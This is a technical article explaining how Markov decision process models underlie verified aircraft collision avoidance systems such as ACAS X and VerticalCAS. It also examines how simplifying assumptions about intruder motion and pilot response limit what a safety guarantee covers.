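# Modelling assumptions in verified aircraft collision avoidance: what a safety guarantee covers when the other aircraft is simplified

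## How collision avoidance became a Markov decision process, and what "verified" means

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre. It works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort for when every earlier means of keeping aircraft apart has failed. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), a European performance standard for these systems, gives the same purpose.

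Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the own aircraft and the other one the intruder, even if the other pilot is doing nothing wrong. An encounter is the period, usually about a minute, when the two come close. An advisory is an instruction to the pilot or autopilot, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". Because collisions are so rare, safety studies instead count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which the two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time.

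### From written rules to a computed table

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) dates from the 1980s, and its second version, TCAS II, became compulsory worldwide on large transport aircraft. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) describe how it works in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. TCAS computes tau, the time left until the aircraft are closest, by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. TCAS treats the intruder as a threat if tau is short and the projected vertical separation is small. It then extends the intruder's path in a straight line and compares it with a standard climb and a standard descent by its own aircraft. It picks the direction that avoids crossing the intruder's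 altitude if that gives enough separation, and otherwise the direction that gives more. Finally, it selects the mildest advisory that achieves the required separation.

Each step needed exceptions. For example, when two aircraft converge very slowly, the intruder can be dangerously near while tau is still large, so the rules include a "modified tau" that drops to zero inside a fixed radius. After several decades of these fixes, the logic contained rules whose justification nobody could recover, and changing one part to correct a problem could cause unexpected problems in another.

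Kochenderfer and his co-authors, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a different division of labour. People would build a probabilistic model of encounters and defend it before the safety community, and a computer would derive the advice from the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took up the idea in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems with a common design. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories as Aircraft Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*, describe its main members:

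- ACAS Xa, for airliners and other present users of TCAS, issues vertical advisories.
- ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, can also issue horizontal advisories.
- ACAS Xr, still in development, is for helicopters and for the new air taxis.

The ACAS X variants differ in regulatory status. European Union rules allow an airliner to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1, the current version (European Union, 2025). In June 2026, the FAA (2026) listed the Xa and Xu standards as published, its own approval guidance for both as pending, and the Xr standard as in progress.

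### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The next situation depends, with known probabilities, only on the present situation and the present choice. The demonstration problem of Kochenderfer and colleagues has a single intruder without a collision avoidance system, and five quantities describe the situation at any second. Together they form the state, $s = (h, \tau, v_{own}, v_{int}, r)$:

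- $h$ is the intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft.
- $\tau$ is tau, in seconds.
- $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ are the vertical rates of own aircraft and intruder.
- $r$ is the current advisory, if there is one, together with the time left before the pilot responds to it.

An action $a$ is the system's choice in that second to issue no alert, advise a climb or advise a descent. The transition probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one second later. These probabilities contain all the designers' assumptions about how the aircraft move and how the pilot responds. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

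To compare policies the designers need a cost. For a whole encounter $\omega$ it is

$$c(\omega) = C(\omega) + \lambda A(\omega),$$

where $C$ is 1 if an NMAC occurs and 0 otherwise, $A$ is 1 if the system alerts and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the price of an alert relative to an NMAC. Within the calculation the charge falls in the second that incurs it. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 on reaching $\tau = 0$ with less than 100 ft of vertical separation, $\lambda$ on issuing the first advisory, and 0 otherwise.

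The computer then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ over the next $k$ decisions, with $J_0 = 0$ everywhere. Each pass applies

$$J_{k+1}(h,\tau,v_{own},v_{int},r) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, J_k(s') \Big].$$

In this model tau falls by exactly one second per step, so the passes sweep backwards in time. The first pass computes the values of the states at $\tau = 0$, where the aircraft either are in conflict or are not. The next uses those results to compute the values at $\tau = 1$, and so on. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that attains the minimum. The sweep accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne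 Collision Avoidance System* that the computation for an early version of ACAS X took about ten minutes on a desktop machine and produced a table of roughly 300 megabytes.

In an invented example, suppose an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, and take the last second at which an advisory can still help. If the probability of an NMAC is 0.30 without an alert and 0.05 with a climb, the expected penalty is 0.30 for not alerting and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for climbing, so the optimal action is to climb. If the two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.01, the expected penalties are 0.08 and 0.11, so the optimal action is not to alert, although a climb would be safer. An optimal policy minimises the expected penalty under the chosen weights, so it can accept some avoidable risk. The Flight Safety Foundation (2014) reports example weights of 1 for an NMAC and 0.01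 for an alert, which an FAA contractor presented at a safety forum in Brussels. The designers tune such weights until the behaviour suits pilots and controllers as well as safety analysts.

All optimisation is done before flight. Once a second in flight, the equipment estimates the state from its sensors, looks up the expected cost of each available action and selects the action with the lowest. Because the sensors are imprecise, it averages each action's cost over the states that are plausible given the measurements. This approximation, known as QMDP, treats uncertainty about the state as though it would vanish after one step.

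### Measuring the benefit

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{with the system})}{\Pr(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{without the system})}.$$

A value of 0 means the system prevents every NMAC, 1 means it has no benefit, and anything above 1 means it increases the risk. Analysts estimate the ratio by simulating the same encounters with and without the system. They include a higher proportion of dangerous encounters than real traffic contains, and use weights to correct for this. If encounter $i$ has weight $w_i$, and ends in an NMAC with probability $p_i$ with the system and $q_i$ without it, the estimate is $\sum_i w_i p_i \,/\, \sum_i w_i q_i$. Katz and colleagues cite International Civil Aviation Organization targets of 0.18 against intruders without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against intruders with one.

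The risk ratio combines two kinds of failure. Unresolved NMACs are those that would have happened anyway and that the system fails to prevent, while induced NMACs happen only because own aircraft followed an advisory. In the 2010 simulations of Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.0554, of which unresolved NMACs contributed 0.0289 and induced NMACs 0.0264. Nearly half of the remaining risk came from encounters that would have ended safely without TCAS.

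### A chain of stand-ins

Between real traffic and the equipment in the aircraft lies a series of substitutes, each simpler or more compact than the one before:

1. An encounter model stands in for real traffic. It is a statistical generator, usually fitted to radar tracks, that can produce as many test encounters as a simulation needs.
2. The planning model is simpler again. This is the MDP itself, in which the aircraft follow a few basic laws of motion with random disturbances.
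3. A grid stands in for the continuous states of the planning model. In the 2010 study it had 21 values for each of the first four state variables and 11 for the advisory, or about 2.14 million states.
4. A table holds the expected costs computed at the grid points, and the equipment interpolates between them.
5. In some designs a neural network replaces the table, because it takes up far less memory.

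A check can compare any two of these links, and its result holds for those two. In the 2010 study, Kochenderfer and colleagues proved that no policy can have the same alert rate as an optimal policy for the MDP and a lower conflict rate. The theorem concerns an earlier link than the policy they tested, which they computed on a grid. When they simulated that policy under the planning model's own laws of motion, its conflict rate never fell below 0.006. Simpler policies, which alert once the estimated probability of conflict passes a threshold, reached zero if they alerted often enough. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the coarseness of the grid.

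A larger gap appeared when the evaluation moved from the planning model to the encounter model. In 500,000 encounters generated from radar-based statistics, the computed policy had a risk ratio of 0.136, against 0.0554 for TCAS. It also alerted far less, in 13.1% of encounters against 51.1%, so part of the difference reflects the penalty on alerts. The paper names other causes too. The planning model left out horizontal motion, and the logic treated sensor estimates as exact and could not strengthen or reverse an advisory once issued.

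Two years of further development reversed the ranking. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. The TCAS estimate had changed by more than half between the two publications, which suggests that a risk ratio depends on the encounters used for testing as well as on the system. The same article reports that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not explicitly included such approaches in the planning model.

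### What a guarantee asserts

"Verified" is an incomplete description without the links the analysis compared and the conditions it covered. Whatever the method, a safety guarantee for a collision avoidance system is conditional. The stated property holds if the intruder, pilot and sensors behave as assumed. Those assumptions may be narrow (an intruder that never changes its vertical rate) or wide (one that may accelerate in any direction up to a limit).

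The property comes in two forms, which are easy to confuse. The first is that no NMAC occurs for any behaviour in the assumption set. A single counterexample inside the set refutes this claim. Behaviour outside the set does not refute it, but the guarantee does not cover that behaviour either. The second form is a bound on probability, such as "an NMAC occurs in at most one encounter in 10,000". For this form, the assumption set must include how often each behaviour occurs as well as which behaviours are possible. If sudden level-offs are twice as common in real traffic as in the model, the bound may fail even though the model contains every manoeuvre that pilots fly.

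A system can also meet a probability bound and still fail every time in particular encounters. In one of the 2010 simulations, the intruder was climbing at about 1,800 ft/min and the computed policy advised a descent, which was reasonable on the evidence at that moment. The intruder then levelled off, own aircraft continued down into its path, and an NMAC followed. TCAS, which could strengthen its advisory, resolved the same encounter. Failures of this type occurred in roughly 0.011% of encounters, which is rare enough that the average over all encounters can easily stay within a bound. Simulation also yields an estimate with sampling error, which becomes a bound only when its statistical confidence is stated explicitly.

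The two forms are connected, because if a system provably avoids every NMAC within its assumption set, and real encounters fall outside that set with probability $\delta$, then the probability of an NMAC is at most $\delta$. The value of $\delta$ has to come from observing real traffic, pilots and sensors, since it cannot be derived from the proof. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledged that their own method similarly assumes that its internal model of motion and sensor performance is correct. They recommended simulating such a system before deployment under a range of models that gradually depart from the internal one, to find out how wrong the internal model can be before performance suffers badly.

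## The simplifications built into the models

Listing a planning model's assumptions is the first step in finding out how wrong the model can be before performance suffers. Most of the assumptions are there to limit the size of the table that the computer has to fill.

### The number of states

In the 2010 demonstration problem, tau stands in for everything that happens horizontally. Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out what a full description would need instead: the range and bearing of the intruder, both ground speeds, both turn rates, and the heading of one aircraft relative to the other. Those seven variables, together with relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the advisory state, make 11. With 21 grid values for each, the number of states is

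$$21^{11} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{14}.$$

Storing a four-byte value for each of three actions in every state would take about 4 petabytes, more than ten million times the size of the 300-megabyte table in early ACAS X.

Dropping a variable divides the number of combinations by 21, and the simplest way to drop one is to assume that it never changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest assuming constant ground speeds and turn rates, which would cut the horizontal variables from seven to three and their combinations from 1.8 billion to 9,261. But speeds and turn rates still differ between encounters, so the equipment on board would have to run the horizontal calculation in flight, using the values it has just measured.

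In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues started with 26 numbers describing the position, orientation, speeds and rates of two aircraft. Allowing only two values for each would give 67 million states, so they reduced the description to five numbers: horizontal and vertical distance, closing speed, and the two vertical rates. They then refined the grid until the solver became impractically slow, and stopped at 6,768 states, with three bins for the closing speed.

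### Straight lines and a constant closing speed

TCAS projects both aircraft forward once a second using formulas rather than a precomputed table, so it assumes straight paths and a constant closing speed. Modified tau is a partial exception because it allows for an intruder that accelerates towards own aircraft, but only in one fixed pattern. An intruder that levels off, turns or starts a descent departs from the projected path.

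Designers of straight-line systems usually compensate by enlarging the region that counts as a conflict, but Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that this raises the alert rate. Other systems alert if any possible manoeuvre by the intruder could cause a conflict. They also alert too often, because they treat unlikely manoeuvres the same as likely ones. A probabilistic model is meant to avoid both problems by weighting each possible future by its probability, so its performance depends heavily on whether the weights are realistic.

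The 2010 planning model made vertical motion probabilistic but kept the constant closing speed, so tau counts down steadily whatever the pilots do. The same countdown appears in VerticalCAS, one of two open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu because parts of the real family were not public. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, write the definition out:

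$$\tau = \frac{r - r_p}{r_v},$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance, $r_p$ is 500 ft and $r_v$ is the relative horizontal speed. A turn or a change of speed would alter the true time remaining, but the model has no variable in which to record it.

In the 2010 problem, every encounter also ends with the aircraft at the same horizontal position, so the model has no intruder that passes safely to one side. Kochenderfer and colleagues accept that it adequately represents only head-on encounters in two dimensions. The state also omits $r_v$, and therefore how long the aircraft stay horizontally close. For an intruder that passes directly over or under, that time is $2r_p/r_v$, or about 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 480 knots and 50 seconds at 12 knots. At equal tau, the policy receives the same input for both encounters. Julian and colleagues therefore had to plan for the worst case in their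 safety analysis, in which $r_v$ approaches zero and the vertical separation has to last indefinitely.

### Vertical motion as noise

Nearly all of these models treat the intruder's vertical acceleration as white noise, drawing a new value each second from a distribution with mean zero, independent of the last value. The average forecast is still a straight line, but the spread around it grows with time.

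The acceleration noise in each second is independent of the noise in the second before. A real pilot who levels off accelerates in one direction for several seconds and then stops, so the acceleration in one second is a good guide to the acceleration in the next. A Markov model can represent that only if the state includes the present acceleration or the pilot's intention, and adding a variable with 21 values would make the table 21 times larger.

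Published models use different noise levels. The 2010 problem uses a standard deviation of 1 ft/s². A later model by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, uses 3 ft/s². Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) also use 3 ft/s² in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, for which they rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from its publications. They write the noise as $N(0, 3)$ and define the second number as the standard deviation, although in many texts it would be the variance. Their discrete approximation is consistent with this definition, since it places a probability of 1/6 on each of $\pm 3\sqrt{3}$, which gives a variance of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 27 = 9$.

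VerticalCAS replaces the bell curve with three accelerations: zero with probability 0.5, and an eighth of g up or down with probability 0.25 each. Their standard deviation is about 2.8 ft/s². Temizer and colleagues use five values between −10 and 10 ft/s², with a standard deviation of about 5.5 ft/s².

### A level-off in numbers

To see what the noise can represent, take an intruder climbing at 1,800 ft/min, or 30 ft/s, with 20 seconds to go until closest approach. Let $w_j$ be the acceleration drawn with $j$ full seconds left after the current one. It displaces the intruder by $(j + \tfrac{1}{2})\,w_j$ feet by the end, so after $n$ seconds the variance of the deviation from a straight line is

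$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \left(j + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \sigma^2 \left(\frac{n^3}{3} - \frac{n}{12}\right).$$

For $\sigma = 1$ ft/s² and $n = 20$ this is 2,665 ft², and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 52 ft.

If the intruder levels off at 0.25 g (about 8 ft/s²), as it might on reaching its assigned altitude, it climbs another 56 ft over 3.7 seconds and then stops climbing. On a straight line it would have climbed 600 ft, so it ends up 544 ft below the forecast.

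| Noise model | Standard deviation of acceleration | Spread after 20 s | Size of the level-off in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 demonstration problem | 1 ft/s² | 52 ft | 10.5 |
| VerticalCAS | 2.8 ft/s² | 147 ft | 3.7 |
| Partially controlled model; rebuilt ACAS X | 3 ft/s² | 155 ft | 3.5 |
| Temizer and colleagues' model | 5.5 ft/s² | 283 ft | 1.9 |

At 10.5 standard deviations, an ordinary manoeuvre is practically impossible under the equations. At 3.5, a downward deviation of this size has a probability of about 1 in 4,500, which still looks low for something that climbing aircraft do routinely. Even that figure overstates the probability of a level-off, because it counts every path that ends 544 ft low. A level-off needs at least three draws in a row near −8 ft/s². With a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², one draw that low has a probability of about 1 in 270, and three in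 succession about 1 in 20 million, so larger noise widens the spread of paths without making the model much better at representing the manoeuvre.

However, the system updates the original 20-second forecast every second, using the intruder's newly observed altitude and vertical rate. Two seconds into the level-off, the intruder is climbing at only 14 ft/s, and the error at closest approach has shrunk from 544 ft to about 238 ft. After four seconds, the intruder is level and the straight-line forecast is correct again.

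The remaining problem is timing. Suppose the level-off begins 10 seconds before closest approach, while own aircraft is flying level with no advisory. If the system reacts after one second and the pilot needs another five, four seconds are left. A standard climb gains about 60 ft in that time, less than the 100 ft that defines an NMAC. The costs in the table carry the same error, because value iteration uses the same noise to calculate in advance how the encounter will develop after each new observation. They therefore give too little weight to keeping a margin against a sudden level-off.

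The grid complicates the comparison, at least for the computed policy, because its altitude points are 100 ft apart. When the relative altitude should change by 30 ft in a second, interpolation assigns a probability of 0.7 to no change and 0.3 to a jump of 100 ft. The average is correct, but each step adds a standard deviation of about 46 ft, which grows to about 205 ft over 20 steps. That is four times the 52 ft due to the noise, and it reduces the level-off to less than three standard deviations. Temizer and colleagues note more generally that dividing the space into bins makes transitions uncertain even where the physics is deterministic. This blurring is at best an accidental safeguard, because it shifts the intruder's altitude but, unlike a level-off, leaves its vertical rate unchanged, and because it shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

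Kochenderfer and colleagues knew that the noise in their planning model was simpler than the encounter model they tested the policy on. They proposed trying a richer planning model and keeping the simple one if the gain was small.

### Level intruders, fixed speeds and momentary turns

The assumption that the intruder always flies level is stronger, and it entered VerticalCAS late. The table that Julian and Kochenderfer computed has 36.4 million states and includes the intruder's vertical rate. They removed that input when they trained the neural networks for their reachability analysis, which tracks every situation the aircraft could get into. The analysis therefore covers only intruders that neither climb nor descend, so the level-off above cannot occur in it. They removed the input to limit the size of the analysis, which even without it divided the space into 653,600 cells and needed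 52.5 million queries to a verification tool. Restoring the intruder's vertical rate with 43 intervals, as many as they used for the own aircraft's, would have raised the number of queries to over 2 billion. The networks of Julian and colleagues, which serve a different kind of check, keep the intruder's vertical rate as an input.

HorizontalCAS, the companion system, advises turns. Here tau is the time until vertical separation is lost, and the model includes the full horizontal geometry except for speed. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed own aircraft at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, which left 21.8 million states. Allowing ten speeds for each aircraft would have raised the number to 2.18 billion. The fixed values exclude any intruder that speeds up or slows down, and they make own aircraft slightly faster in every encounter. HorizontalCAS resembles early ACAS Xu prototypes but does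 not reproduce them, so its fixed speeds are not evidence about the ACAS Xu tables.

"Constant turn rate" has two meanings in this literature. In the 2010 proposal for reducing the horizontal variables, the rate stays the same for the whole encounter, which suits an aircraft in a long turn but not one that is about to begin or end a turn. In HorizontalCAS, the rate is constant for only one second at a time. Each second it is drawn at random, and is zero with probability 0.5, or 1°/s to the left or right with probability 0.25 each. This is white noise again, applied to heading. After 30 seconds, the standard deviation of the intruder's heading change is only about 4°, while a steady turn at 1°/s would change the heading by 30°. The model allows a 1°/s turn in any given second, but the probability of that turn continuing for all 30 seconds is less than one in a billion billion.

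The drone model in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) combines several of these simplifications. Both aircraft stay at one altitude and a constant speed, and the intruder takes a new random turn rate at each step. Small drones climb poorly and may face a low ceiling, so it makes sense for them to avoid other aircraft by turning. Sunberg and colleagues also give the smaller state space as a reason for fixing altitude and speed.

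The design has two layers, which make different assumptions about the intruder. A simple rule picks the heading closest to the drone's goal that keeps a distance $D$ from the intruder, assuming the intruder flies straight. An MDP policy then adjusts $D$ from moment to moment to allow for random turns. TCAS also uses margins to compensate for its straight-line forecast, but its designers set them by hand.

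### Separating vertical from horizontal motion

Fixing a variable is not the only way to shrink the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos split the problem in two, which let them drop the constant closing speed. If the system gives only vertical advice, it controls vertical motion and has no influence on horizontal motion. Call the vertical and advisory variables $s_c$ (controlled) and the horizontal ones $s_u$ (uncontrolled), and let $G$ be the set of horizontal states in which the aircraft are within 500 ft. The split is valid under three conditions:

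1. The next horizontal state depends only on the present horizontal state.
2. The encounter ends when $s_u$ enters $G$, at a cost that depends only on $s_c$.
3. Until then, the cost of each second depends only on $s_c$ and the action.

The computer solves the vertical half as before, with tau as a known countdown. This yields $J_k(s_c, a)$, the expected cost of action $a$ with $k$ seconds to go. For the horizontal half it computes $D_k(s_u)$, the probability that the aircraft first come within 500 ft in exactly $k$ seconds. $D_0$ is 1 inside $G$ and 0 elsewhere, and outside $G$

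$$D_k(s_u) = \sum_{s_u'} T(s_u, s_u')\, D_{k-1}(s_u'),$$

where $T(s_u, s_u')$ is the probability of moving from $s_u$ to $s_u'$ in one second. In flight the equipment combines the two tables:

$$J^*(s,a) = D_{\bar K}(s_u)\, J_{\bar K}(s_c,a) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} D_k(s_u)\, J_k(s_c,a).$$

The terms marked $\bar K$ cover the case in which no horizontal conflict occurs within the planning horizon of $K = 39$ seconds.

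The two halves have about 213,000 and 730,000 states. A joint table would have to cover every combination, about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$, and would need more than a terabyte. The two separate tables fit into 500 megabytes and took under four minutes to compute on an ordinary processor core.

The policy now uses a probability distribution for tau instead of a single value. In one simulated encounter, dividing range by closing speed gave 21.65 seconds until horizontal conflict. The distribution gave about a 40% chance of no horizontal conflict within 40 seconds, and a mean time to conflict of about 12 seconds if there was one. Both aircraft can now turn and change speed, but their horizontal accelerations are again modelled as white noise, with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s².

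Treating horizontal and vertical motion separately assumes that they are independent, an assumption that earlier TCAS studies also made, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues. It excludes an intruder that turns and descends in one manoeuvre, and a pilot who responds to a climb advisory by turning as well. The split also cannot be used as it stands for a system that issues turn advisories, because the system would then be controlling horizontal motion too. Planning stops at the first moment of horizontal conflict, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos argue that adequate vertical separation at that moment usually means the encounter is over. A slow overtaking intruder is an exception, because it may stay within 500 ft for most of a minute.

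### One intruder that never reacts, and a punctual pilot

The unequipped intruder in the 2010 problem does not respond to own aircraft. Temizer and colleagues describe their intruder as "oblivious to ownship", and Sunberg and colleagues also leave reacting intruders to later work. A real intruder may carry TCAS and receive its own advisory, or its pilot may see own aircraft and turn away.

Modelling two equipped aircraft would require a policy that chooses a pair of actions every second, one for each aircraft. With three actions per aircraft there would be nine pairs, and with the nine advisories of VerticalCAS there would be 81. Kochenderfer and colleagues sketch such a joint policy but note that sensor errors may give the two aircraft different estimates of the state, which could lead them to select actions from different pairs. To prevent this, they suggest letting one aircraft dictate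 both actions over a data link, much as TCAS units already coordinate.

All the MDP models described so far also include only one intruder. In the 2010 problem, a second intruder would add its own relative altitude, tau and vertical rate, multiplying the number of states by 9,261, from 2.14 million to about 20 billion. Encounters with several intruders are rare and contribute little to total risk, but Kochenderfer and colleagues still want any future logic to handle them. Julian and Kochenderfer note that systems such as ACAS X use the stored cost of every action to choose a response to several intruders. This method combines solutions computed for one intruder at a time, without a planning model that represents the intruders together.

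The last assumption is about how own aircraft responds to an advisory. In the 2010 problem, the pilot waits exactly five seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 ft/min. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use the same response for a first advisory, but a three-second delay and one third g for later ones. Neither model includes late, weak or opposite responses. A need to limit the number of states cannot explain the fixed delay, because it takes 11 advisory states and a random delay would need only five. The assumption more likely comes from TCAS, whose own projections also use five seconds and 0.25 g.

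Because of the fixed delay, an advisory issued in the last five seconds has no effect, so an optimal policy does not issue one, even if the aircraft are at the same altitude. Julian and colleagues patched this in VerticalCAS by using the advisory for six seconds remaining whenever less time is left. For earlier advisories, each further second of delay would reduce separation by 25 ft once the climb is established. The models for unmanned aircraft are even more optimistic because they assume that own aircraft responds instantly. In Temizer and colleagues' model it immediately applies the chosen acceleration, and in Sunberg and colleagues' model it immediately takes up any permitted bank angle.

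### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Where it appears | Main reason | Behaviour left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder continues in a straight line | TCAS, as Kochenderfer and colleagues describe it; heading rule of Sunberg and colleagues | Fast projection by formula | Level-offs, turns, new climbs and descents |
| Constant closing speed | Kochenderfer and colleagues; VerticalCAS | Tau replaces seven horizontal variables | Turns, speed changes, intruders that pass to one side |
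| White-noise vertical acceleration | Kochenderfer and colleagues; Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos; von Essen and Giannakopoulou; Temizer and colleagues; VerticalCAS | Acceleration stays out of the state | Manoeuvres sustained over several seconds |
| Intruder in level flight | Reachability analysis of VerticalCAS by Julian and Kochenderfer | Fewer cells and queries | Every climbing or descending intruder |
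| Constant speed | HorizontalCAS; Sunberg and colleagues | Removes both speeds from the state | Acceleration and deceleration |
| Turn rate constant for the whole encounter | Proposal by Kochenderfer and colleagues | Removes both turn rates from the state | The start and end of a turn |
| Turn rate redrawn at each step | HorizontalCAS; Sunberg and colleagues | Turn rate stays out of the state | Long, steady turns |
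| Horizontal motion independent of vertical | Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos | 500 megabytes instead of over a terabyte | Climbing or descending turns, turns in response to an advisory |
| Intruder does not react | Kochenderfer and colleagues; Sunberg and colleagues; Temizer and colleagues | No joint choice of actions | Evasive action, coordinated advisories |
| Single intruder | All the MDP models above | Three more variables for each extra intruder | Encounters with several aircraft |
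| Pilot responds after 5 s at 0.25 g | TCAS; Kochenderfer and colleagues; Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos | Probably carried over from TCAS | Late, weak, opposite or missing responses |

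## What theory says about a policy computed from a wrong model

Each assumption in the table above makes some of the planning model's transition probabilities wrong. The standard result on such errors is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's performance can differ between the model and the real environment. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study learning algorithms. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves its tightest form, and the proof can be extended to collision avoidance in a few lines.

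### A bound for a fixed policy

Suppose the real encounter and the modelled one start in the same state, and own aircraft follows the same policy in both. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the true probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one second under that policy, and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ the modelled probability. The overlap of the two distributions is $\sum_{s'} \min(P(s' \mid s), \hat P(s' \mid s))$, and their total variation distance is 1 minus the overlap. This distance is also the largest difference between the true and modelled probabilities of any event in that second. Assume the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state.

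After $t$ seconds the encounter is in state $s$ with probability $p_t(s)$ in reality and $\hat p_t(s)$ in the model. Let $m_t(s)$ be the smaller of the two. Both environments send at least $m_t(s)$ of their probability through state $s$, so

$$\sum_{s'} m_{t+1}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_s m_t(s) \sum_{s'} \min\big(P(s' \mid s), \hat P(s' \mid s)\big) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_s m_t(s).$$

The overlap starts at 1 and keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of itself each second, which leaves at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ after $T$ seconds. If the state records whether an NMAC has occurred, "an NMAC within $T$ seconds" is an event about the final state. Therefore

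$$\big|\Pr(\text{NMAC}) - \widehat{\Pr}(\text{NMAC})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

The linear form $T\varepsilon$ adds an error of $\varepsilon$ every second. Lobel and Parr criticise older proofs for this, because the total eventually exceeds 1, the largest possible probability.

### Twenty seconds with a slightly wrong noise level

If a model gives the intruder's acceleration a standard deviation of 3 ft/s² and the true value is 3.3 ft/s², an error of 10%, the total variation distance between the two normal distributions is about 0.046. Over 20 seconds, the linear bound is 0.92 and the tighter one is 0.61. So if the model predicts an NMAC in 1% of such encounters, the tighter bound guarantees only that the true figure is at most 62%. Even with a 1% error in the standard deviation, the tighter bound is about 0.09.

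To guarantee the NMAC probability to within $10^{-4}$ over 20 seconds, $\varepsilon$ must be about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The standard deviation would then have to be correct to one part in 100,000. Estimating it that precisely would take nearly five billion independent samples, or about 1.3 million flight hours at one sample per second, even if acceleration really were Gaussian white noise.

The actual effect of the 10% error is far smaller. Suppose the straight-line forecast puts the intruder 500 ft above own aircraft at closest approach, and own aircraft does not manoeuvre. The larger noise widens the spread after 20 seconds from 155 ft to 170 ft. The probability that the intruder ends up within 100 ft vertically rises from 0.48% to 0.92%. This increase is about 140 times smaller than the bound of 0.61, but it nearly doubles the risk. A bound on the difference between two small probabilities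 barely limits their ratio, and safety cases for collision avoidance depend on small probabilities.

The bound is loose because the proof makes two worst-case assumptions. It assumes that the error in every second increases the chance of a collision, and that all the probability on which the two environments disagree corresponds to an NMAC in one and a safe passage in the other. Neither assumption can be dropped without further information. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state example, which translates here into a safe state and an NMAC. In the model the safe state is permanent, while in reality it leads to an NMAC with probability $\varepsilon$ each second. The two NMAC probabilities then differ by exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore aims to improve how engineers fit a simulator, because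 no tighter analysis of the gap is available.

Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. The three accelerations in VerticalCAS spread the intruder's path about as widely as a bell curve with a spread of 3 ft/s² would. However, a continuous curve gives zero probability to any three exact values, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, and the bound gives no useful limit. Lobel and Parr mention related work that measures the error differently, for models in which nearby states have similar futures.

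### Where the bound is useful

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a tighter version of this result, which averages the total variation distance over the states the policy visits in the model instead of using the worst state. Over $T$ steps, the bound is the sum of the expected distances at each step. If the distance is 0.046 in states where an encounter spends a tenth of a second on average, and zero elsewhere, the bound falls to 0.0046.

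The bound is also useful when departures from the model are rare. Suppose the intruder follows the model but has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ each second of starting to do something else. Over 20 seconds this adds at most $10^{-4}$ to the NMAC probability, however violent the manoeuvre, because the bound already counts every encounter with such a departure as an NMAC. This is the earlier argument about $\delta$, the probability that an encounter falls outside the assumption set, with $\delta$ bounded by the sum of the per-second probabilities. Ordinary level-offs are much too common for this argument to give a useful bound.

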